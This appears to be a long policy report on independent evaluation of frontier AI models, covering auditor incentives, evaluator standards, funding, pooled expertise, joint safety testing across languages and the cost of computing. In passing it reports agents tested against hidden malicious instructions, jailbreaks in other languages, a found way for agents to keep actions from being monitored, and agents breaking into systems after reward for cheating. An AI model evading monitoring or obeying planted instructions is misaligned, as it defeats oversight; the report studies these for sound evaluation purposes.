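- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring auditors who were more honest. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution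 by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same auditor may report differently depending on who chooses and pays it and whether anyone checks its work. The effect is probably not the same size in AI, because Gujarat's audits were close to worthless at the start, whereas METR has published several findings that AI companies would have preferred not to see. The trial also tested several changes together, so we can't infer from it what central payment would achieve without back-checks.

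Back-checks are the hardest part to copy, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney but nobody can measure the risk of hidden misalignment that way. A second evaluator could still repeat a fixed test on the same model, or count how many times a company had run one, if the company gave it access. Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another, and only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish a factory based on an honest report, while most AI evaluators report to no one with that power.

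### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it applies the standard under five headings:

1. Access and resources. The evaluator gets a model close to the version that will go on sale, asks for one without safeguards, and tells readers if its access was insufficient.
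2. Conflicts of interest. No payment depends on the result, the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses other conflicts.
3. Autonomy. The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own report.
4. Transparency. The report includes enough detail about the tests, settings and results for readers to interpret them.
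5. Sensitive information. The evaluator may withhold hazardous or confidential material, but a developer can't use redactions to hide poor results. The evaluator states whether redactions affected its conclusions.

Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, finds large gaps in the second of these. The standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not a job they left last month or one they have been offered. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 bars control by the developer but not expressly by a competitor, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's stake. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator's donors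 can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

A few more questions on the checklist would easily close most of these gaps, but disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed standard for full audits.

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that sets out five conditions for evaluators' work inside companies. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

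1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day, and their joint business group appears to break this condition. A plain fee for the evaluation would not.
2. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. OpenAI's four assessors go some way towards this.
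3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data. OpenAI has given Transluce a route to a board committee.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from lawsuits and a source of funding that evaluators can trust to continue. A company that pays its evaluator directly will find the second part hard to guarantee.
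5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to this.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if companies accepted the letter. That is a reason to read it as an opening position in a negotiation, but its conditions are sensible, and the fourth addresses a problem that AEF-1's disclosure rules do not cover.

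### Who else could choose and pay?

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Funding has grown. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors often pay commitments over several years. But Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity averages at least $200 million a year, so company money could soon far exceed the donations that pay for independent work.

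Five remedies are under discussion. They differ in who picks the evaluator as well as who pays, and the Gujarat trial changed both.

| Remedy | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies, by a formula | Companies can leave, or influence the fund's rules |
| Levy | A public body, if the law says so | AI companies, by law | Needs legislation |
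| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The company or the state | Few qualified evaluators to choose from |
| Philanthropy | The company still decides whom to let in | Donors | Donors can stop giving or have stakes of their own |
| Accreditation | The company, from an approved list | Usually the company | Evaluators still compete to please the company |

Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for the pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period, as British rules require of financial auditors, and would have a protected way to report interference.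 The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and provide the first money. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a company unhappy with its assessors could stop paying, which it couldn't do under a levy.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far. In 2024, donors gave about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Koivula and Tlaie consider such support unpredictable and too small for a whole industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects instead that some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was a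 founding adviser to Transluce, and co-founded AI Underwriting Company, which is one of AVERI's donors. Such links don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they do mean that evaluators who agree with one another may be less independent than they look.

Accreditation would set a minimum standard of competence and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on what to require of outside evaluators. Brundage suggests a body modelled on the one the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors. It would check the quality of AI audits and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Its checks would resemble Gujarat's back-checks if its inspectors could repeat some of the audit work and didn't only read the paperwork.

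The closest match to the Gujarat system would be to fund evaluations through a levy, with a regulator assigning the evaluators and a second team repeating part of each assessment. Philanthropic funding is worth having, but it changes only who pays, and the company still decides which evaluators to invite.

### Does dependent evaluation reassure people falsely?

Some critics think that evaluation on these terms does more harm than good. An evaluator spends a few days with a model and reports that it found no dangerous ability. The company cites the test in its system card, and the public takes this as approval, although the evaluator had no power to stop the release. Critics also object that the company may go ahead unless an outsider shows that the model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. On this view, donors would do better to fund campaigns for binding rules.

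Bak-Coleman treats the problem as one of trust, asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded charities that support the groups checking those companies. METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the whole funding structure might fail that test.

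Citing outside tests can give readers false reassurance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 cited outside testing in support of its own figures on the pace of research, although METR had spent only ten days with one model. A reader could easily have thought the outside evidence was stronger than it was.

Evaluators reply that they never claimed to provide the oversight that critics accuse them of faking. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It describes that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's priority was to develop methods that a government or another auditor could later use. This is a good answer to the charge that evaluation distracts from regulation, because a law can't usefully require tests that nobody knows how to run. It is a weaker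 answer to the charge that evaluations falsely reassure people, because METR's caveats appear in its own posts and many people will see only the company's summary.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR access after it had criticised Anthropic's risk reports and found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which is some evidence that evaluators can report bad news without being shut out. But both companies were under heavy public pressure to accept outside evaluators at the time, and METR was the best-known one they could invite. A smaller, less prominent evaluator would have more reason to fear losing access over a harsh finding.

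## Who has the expertise, and how can it be pooled?

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still not know enough to judge a safety test. A single test of biological risk can require virologists, statisticians, machine-learning researchers, security specialists and people who speak the users' languages. Few evaluators employ all of these, so the field has tried several ways of pooling expertise.

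### One biological test, six specialists

The company behind Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, bases its claim about pathogens on 200 virology questions and a two-day trial with 40 novices. Each of these specialists could find a fault that the others would probably miss:

| Specialist | What they would check | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Whether the test covers the steps where novices get stuck | Most questions test textbook knowledge |
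| Statistician | Group sizes, random assignment, margins of error | The better-educated volunteers ended up in the search-engine group |
| Machine-learning researcher | Whether the prompts and settings brought out the model's best work | A length limit cut off many answers |
| Security specialist | Whether an attacker could get past the safeguards | A known jailbreak gives users a more helpful model than the novices had |
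| Native speaker | Whether the safeguards work in other languages | The model refuses in English but answers in Kiswahili |
| Weapons expert with a security clearance | Whether the test resembles a real route to a weapon | No serious attacker would take the route tested |

Specialists can find some faults only by working together. Suppose the virologist decides that only 30 of the 200 questions concern the steps where novices get stuck, and Larch scored 38% on those too. The statistician can then calculate the 95% confidence interval, which is wide with so few questions, running from about 21% to 55%. The virologists in the company's study scored 55%, so the result doesn't rule out that Larch matches them on the questions that matter most.

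Governments hold some of the necessary knowledge. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that national security testing depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) says testing also needs operational expertise, because people use models in products that add search, tools and filters.

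Even a full team may not reach a firm answer. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). There is also no agreed limit for such help. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as something researchers still need to develop. Six specialists could therefore agree on every result in the Larch study and still disagree about whether to release the model.

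### Ways to divide the work

A company can bring in several specialist evaluators and divide the work among them. OpenAI has done this with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it describes their first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four is assigned to judge a biological test. Anthropic gave that work to SecureBio. Each specialist can examine its own area in depth, but the company decides what each one covers, and a risk that falls between two assignments may get no attention.

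The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, divides outside work by purpose instead:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment. An outsider might rerun Larch's 200 questions with the same prompts and scoring, or examine whether the results support the claim.
- Robustness work applies the outsider's own methods, such as new questions or attempts to break the safeguards.
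- Supplementation lends the developer skills or staff it lacks. Virologists might design the novice trial, for instance.

Robustness work is most likely to find a danger that the company's own method could not detect. Supplementation can greatly improve a test, but a virologist who designed the test should not later audit it.

Evaluators can also share test suites. MLCommons maintains AILuminate, a family of safety and security benchmarks, and the British and Singaporean institutes offer free testing software, Inspect and Moonshot, that includes many public benchmarks. Sharing saves small teams from writing thousands of questions and makes their results easier to compare. But any fault in the questions affects everyone who uses them, so agreement between two teams is weaker evidence than it seems.

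Other bodies pool expertise to write methods. The AI consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, has brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026, NIST announced that it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Members include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

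Public red-teaming events draw on a much wider range of people. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, for example, visitors tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. A crowd tries things that specialists would not think of, but organisers can't safely let it question an unprotected model about pathogens.

### What the joint exercises found

The best-documented example of pooled expertise is the work of an international network of government institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and the network then ran two larger exercises. The table covers the three main strands of those exercises.

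| | Chat models, February 2025 | Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Agents: hacking, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | A larger closed model and a smaller open one, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not compared |
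| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks | 156 per language | 119 from two benchmarks |
| Main result | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of tasks passed | The choice of benchmark affected success most |

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the chat models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English trailed the best language by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

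A third model graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common difference was that the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model approved the reply because it included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its detail seemed to encourage the user.

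The agents in the second exercise faced three kinds of task. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was asked to post. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, interpret the low pass rates as a sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

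That may be true, but the pass rates exaggerate the danger. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the institutes ran each model only once per language.

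In the hacking tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. Extra computing power stopped helping before an agent had used a million tokens. That result may be out of date, because AISI has since found that more computing power changes the measured ability of newer agents.

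The public can't use these exercises to check Google's or Mistral's safety claims, because the reports don't show which model got which score. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods.

### Making results comparable

The participants found that two teams can run the "same" test and measure different things. Their main lessons were:

- Adapt prompts to the place as well as the language. Canada's institute noticed that a prompt about violating T. S. Eliot's copyright tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright had expired.
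- Translate tasks and tools together. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the software the agent uses, the tool may fail, and the result looks like the model's fault.
- Settle ambiguous cases before testing. Reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.
- Hide the automatic grades from the human reviewers, so that they reach their own view. The institutes adopted this after the chat exercise.
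- Report each kind of task separately, because one overall pass rate hides too much.

The network turned some of this experience into guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score different models the same way but sometimes prompt them differently. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one may hold another back.

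The guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, expert-level skills and the help a model gives users. So it would help someone check Larch's multiple-choice score but not the novice trial, which is the more informative of the two. Early in 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

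### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

Outside experts sometimes find flaws in developers' safety measures. The two researchers whom METR and Redwood sent to OpenAI found flaws including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

These cases prove that the company had missed something, but a fresh team of its own employees might have found the same flaws. Published cases also make outside teams look more successful than they are, because a team that finds nothing attracts little notice. The language exercises come closest to a measurement, since people and a model graded the same answers, but they compare people with a machine rather than outsiders with insiders.

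A better experiment would plant flaws in a model, as the auditing games did, and give an inside team, an outside team and a mixed team the same access and time. Nobody appears to have published one, so for now the case for outside teams rests on a few good examples and on the teams' freedom to report what they find.

### Too few people

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its members have an interest in saying so, because a shortage gives them an excuse not to invite more assessors in. But the same organisations do keep doing this work. In autumn 2026, for example, METR was measuring the pace of Anthropic's research, investigating its break-ins and preparing to work inside OpenAI.

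Many of the people with the right experience gained it at the companies they now assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know what records a company keeps and which official descriptions to doubt. They may also have friends there, share its assumptions or hold a grudge. There seems to be no public count of evaluators who used to work at these companies.

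California's rule for registered auditors is a reasonable compromise. It bars people who were responsible for the audited work within the past 12 months, and a much longer ban would exclude many of the few people who can do the job. Teams can reduce the remaining risk by having former employees explain the company's systems while colleagues without ties to it write the conclusions.

Careful planning also helps a small workforce do more. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute advises evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal.

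### Learning from developers without adopting their questions

Evaluators can learn some things only from the developer, such as how its monitoring works and which of its tests the staff distrust. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outsiders review test methods early, but a reviewer who helped shape a test will find it harder to reject later. Confirming a developer's results has a similar weakness, because it starts from the developer's idea of the danger. If Larch's developer worries only about novices, an outsider who confirms its results may never ask how the model could help a trained biologist.

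Governments that work together face the same problem. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role in the network's exercises. Kenya's staff began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili and later wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation, but other institutes ran the models and set the scoring. The automatic graders in the agent tests were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice this in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders. The records don't show whether Kenya chose this role or had to accept it.

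Developers may soon shape the standards too. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator for US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They know the weaknesses of current tests better than almost anyone, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. But if they control the standard, they could write one that their existing tests already meet. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the many national and international standards efforts as "a cacophony rather than solutions". This lack of coordination makes it easier for an industry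 standard to become the default.

Evaluators can protect their judgement by writing down their doubts before others influence them. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this separately before they discussed their doubts. An embedded team could do the same before the company briefs it, then publish which doubts it dropped and why. Some researchers should also stay outside, where they can pursue questions that no company has agreed to. In its letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to treat them as an addition to broader access for independent researchers.

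## How does private control of computing power limit outside review?

Researchers outside the companies can choose their own questions but have to find their own computing power. They can't afford to repeat large tests or to train comparable models to check what a developer says about training. The leading closed models also run only on machines that their developers own or rent, so the developers set the prices and rate limits, can see the queries, and decide when access ends. More funding would let outsiders repeat more tests, but training comparable models would cost far more than governments spend on checking AI. Funding also wouldn't give outsiders control over models that run on a developer's machines.

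### The cost of repeating a test

Agent tests are expensive because the model works through many steps on every task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That paid for a single run of each test, but agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000.

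A university group can afford smaller tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. In *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos, running nine agents on 222 tasks cost about $9,700. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $14 per task. GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per task and had the second-highest score, so a high cost doesn't guarantee a good result.

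The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen. Evaluators want to test the newest models, which are larger and reason for longer.

Researchers have found ways to evaluate models with less computing, but these work better for ranking models than for testing their safety. On older question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This method keeps only tasks with a pass rate of 30 to 70% in earlier attempts, so it discards the tasks that almost no model can do, which are the most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting from an agent's early behaviour whether it will succeed.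 An evaluator who stopped the run at that point would miss any misbehaviour near the end.

### A worked estimate

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on 300 web tasks, using copies of websites that the evaluator hosts. One pass with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $386, including retries but not hosting, and automatic grading cost less than $4. Suppose a university group wants to repeat the test properly, running it eight times with each of two sets of instructions to see whether the wording affects the result. The model and grading costs below come from the paper, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

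| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use and grading | 16 passes at $390 each | $6,240 |
| Hosting the websites | 10 hours per pass at $5 an hour | $800 |
| Staff | One engineer for 80 hours at $100 an hour | $8,000 |
| Total | | $15,040 |

The total would be about $11,500 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost $166 per pass. A single pass with Opus 5.5 would be enough for a rough check and would cost about $440 plus staff time.

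The estimate depends heavily on how long the tasks are. These web tasks cost about $1.30 each, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at the British institute's hardest hacking test had a median cost of $168. At that price, 16 passes of 300 tasks would cost about $806,000 in model use alone. Analysis can be expensive too. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days.

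### Checking claims about training

Some safety claims are about how a developer's training affected its model. A company might claim that removing pathogen research from the training data removed a dangerous ability, or that rewarding cheating caused its agents to break into other systems. The cleanest check is to train two models that differ only in the data or reward in question. Outsiders can do this with small models, but the result may not hold for a large one.

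Universities used to train many of the largest models. Among notable models in the top quarter for computing used, academic labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

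Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, and Anthropic about 1.19 million, though all three estimates are uncertain. OpenAI used roughly half of its capacity that year to serve customers. The other half was more than 200,000 times the computing power of the typical academic's four chips, even if all four were H100s.

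California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for a training run. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $174 million, and a researcher with four chips would need almost 2,000 years to complete the run.

Chip ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. But Epoch AI also notes that the leading AI developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power. An evaluator with enough money could therefore rent chips, though often from a company that develops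 frontier models itself or has invested in a developer.

### Testing on the developer's machines

An outsider with plenty of chips still couldn't run GPT-6.2 Astra on them, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. To test the model, an outsider has to buy access or be given it.

Developers' prices can determine which tests outsiders run. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to AI agents, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions that cost roughly $220 a month each. Paying for each token might have cost about ten times as much, according to the paper. If the companies tightened the limits on those subscriptions, another group might be unable to afford the same test.

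Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given time, determine how much testing outsiders can do in a short visit. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators unusually high limits so that they could analyse more than a thousand transcripts quickly, but OpenAI could have refused. Developers can also see the test questions unless both sides use a secure enclave. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat tests of it.

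Researchers who rely on free credits face similar uncertainty. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of programmes that gave African researchers free or subsidised computing. None renewed access automatically. OpenAI didn't disclose how long its grants lasted, and researchers had to reapply at its discretion. None of the commercial programmes published rules on what researchers could publish, so researchers can't tell in advance whether they would be refused the next grant because of a harsh finding.

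### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't mean having control over it. Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions:

- Power is divided into design authority, which covers what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which covers the computing power, data, funding and model access.
- Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including for how long.
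- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose a target, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval.

They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
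|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | Two international joint tests and two medical studies | None or minimal in the joint tests; not assessed in the medical studies |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Shared | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | None needed | Two reviews that ran no models | Over their own analysis only |

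Outside reviewers who designed their own tests but did not control the computing infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The Uhura team, for example, designed a test in six African languages but ran it through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, using free credits from OpenAI. The IrokoBench team combined support from five short-term sources.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. But the projects show that control over computing power can matter more than the amount. Sunbird AI used only about 20 hours of chip time, paid for by a foundation grant, and had high independence. Lelapa AI had eight powerful chips through Microsoft credits, which Microsoft could withdraw, and had only partial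 independence.

Another reason Sunbird AI and the SAfriSenti team did well is that they worked with speech and language models they could run themselves. A foundation grant would not have given them the same control over a test of GPT or Claude.

Adan and colleagues also coded the role of each government institute in the international network's three joint exercises, which gave 29 records. The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya aren't recorded as running any. In the July 2025 exercise on agents, four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading, and all except Kenya ran a model. Canada is rich, so national income can't fully explain who ran the tests. The published reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other institutes.

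### Public money for computing

Miles Brundage and many co-authors proposed a remedy in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted governments to spend much more on computing power for academics, who have no financial stake in the results, so that they could check companies' claims. Academics would use it for four purposes:

- building open alternatives to commercial systems
- running local copies of commercial models to look for faults
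- using AI to test other AI systems
- repeating training runs to check how much computing a developer really needed

They preferred public funding because corporate donations rise and fall with the donors' fortunes. They also warned that computing power would not solve everything, that governments would have to weigh the cost against other uses of public money, and that academics should not become too dependent on one supplier.

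The proposal assumed that developers would keep publishing most of their research, but they have since stopped publishing much of what someone would need to copy a leading model. A public grant can't buy a local copy of Claude or GPT, and no academic budget would cover training either one again. Using AI to test AI is now the most practical of the four, but when the model is closed, the public money goes to its developer.

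The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and training. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Bruch (2026) reports that the NSF has awarded $35 million over five years to set up and run a permanent operations centre. The programme exists to promote research and innovation, so projects that check developers' claims have to compete with all the others for support.

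The National Science Foundation announced that one company had promised a million hours on H100 chips to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. That is enough to run 114 chips for a year, a large gift by academic standards. OpenAI's machines at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about 35 minutes.

Public computing doesn't automatically reach the researchers who have the least. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, universities in the top research category accounted for about 71% of users of America's national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

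Britain is also expanding its public computing, with up to £250 million for its AI Research Resource, according to the national research funder UKRI. Evaluators will have to compete for it. In three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). One training run at California's threshold would use about as much. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend prioritizing work that industry is likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models.

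The UK government has promised the AI Security Institute dedicated computing power, so the institute doesn't have to compete in this way. DSIT, the British science ministry, plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year.

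The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about $137 million a day, more than the institute's basic budget for a year. The institute doesn't need to match that spending to test OpenAI's models. More money would let it run longer tests, but it still couldn't make a developer supply a model.

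The same British budget includes £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies will add £200 million in credits for their own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits may be a sensible way to provide computing power for tracking disease, but they would be a poor arrangement if the government later asked the laboratory to judge those companies' models.

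### Reserved capacity and open-weight models

A guaranteed quota would address developers' control more directly. The developer would have to reserve a fixed amount of model use for qualified evaluators, publish the rate limits, and promise not to withdraw access over unwelcome findings. No frontier developer appears to have offered this to outside evaluators in general. Adan and colleagues propose something similar for joint tests and access programmes, where each participant would have its own model access and computing power under written terms that last several years.

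A quota need not be expensive. If OpenAI had reserved 0.01% of its capacity at the end of 2025, evaluators would have had the equivalent of about 174 H100s, or 1.5 million chip-hours a year. That is more than the donation to NAIRR, and renting that much would cost about $3.8 million. Someone independent of the company would have to decide who qualifies, because otherwise the company could give the whole quota to friendly evaluators. A quota of ordinary model use also wouldn't give evaluators access to versions without safeguards.

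Open-weight models give outsiders much more freedom. Anyone with enough chips can run one privately, change it and repeat a test years later. These models are also quite close to the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

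Outsiders can use open models to develop tests and to study how training affects behaviour, but they can't verify OpenAI's claims about Astra by studying GLM-5.2. Researchers also tend to study the models they can access. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at a leading AI conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. If the same happens with today's open models, outsiders may come to know them very well but study the most capable models much less.

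### Do access and skill matter more?

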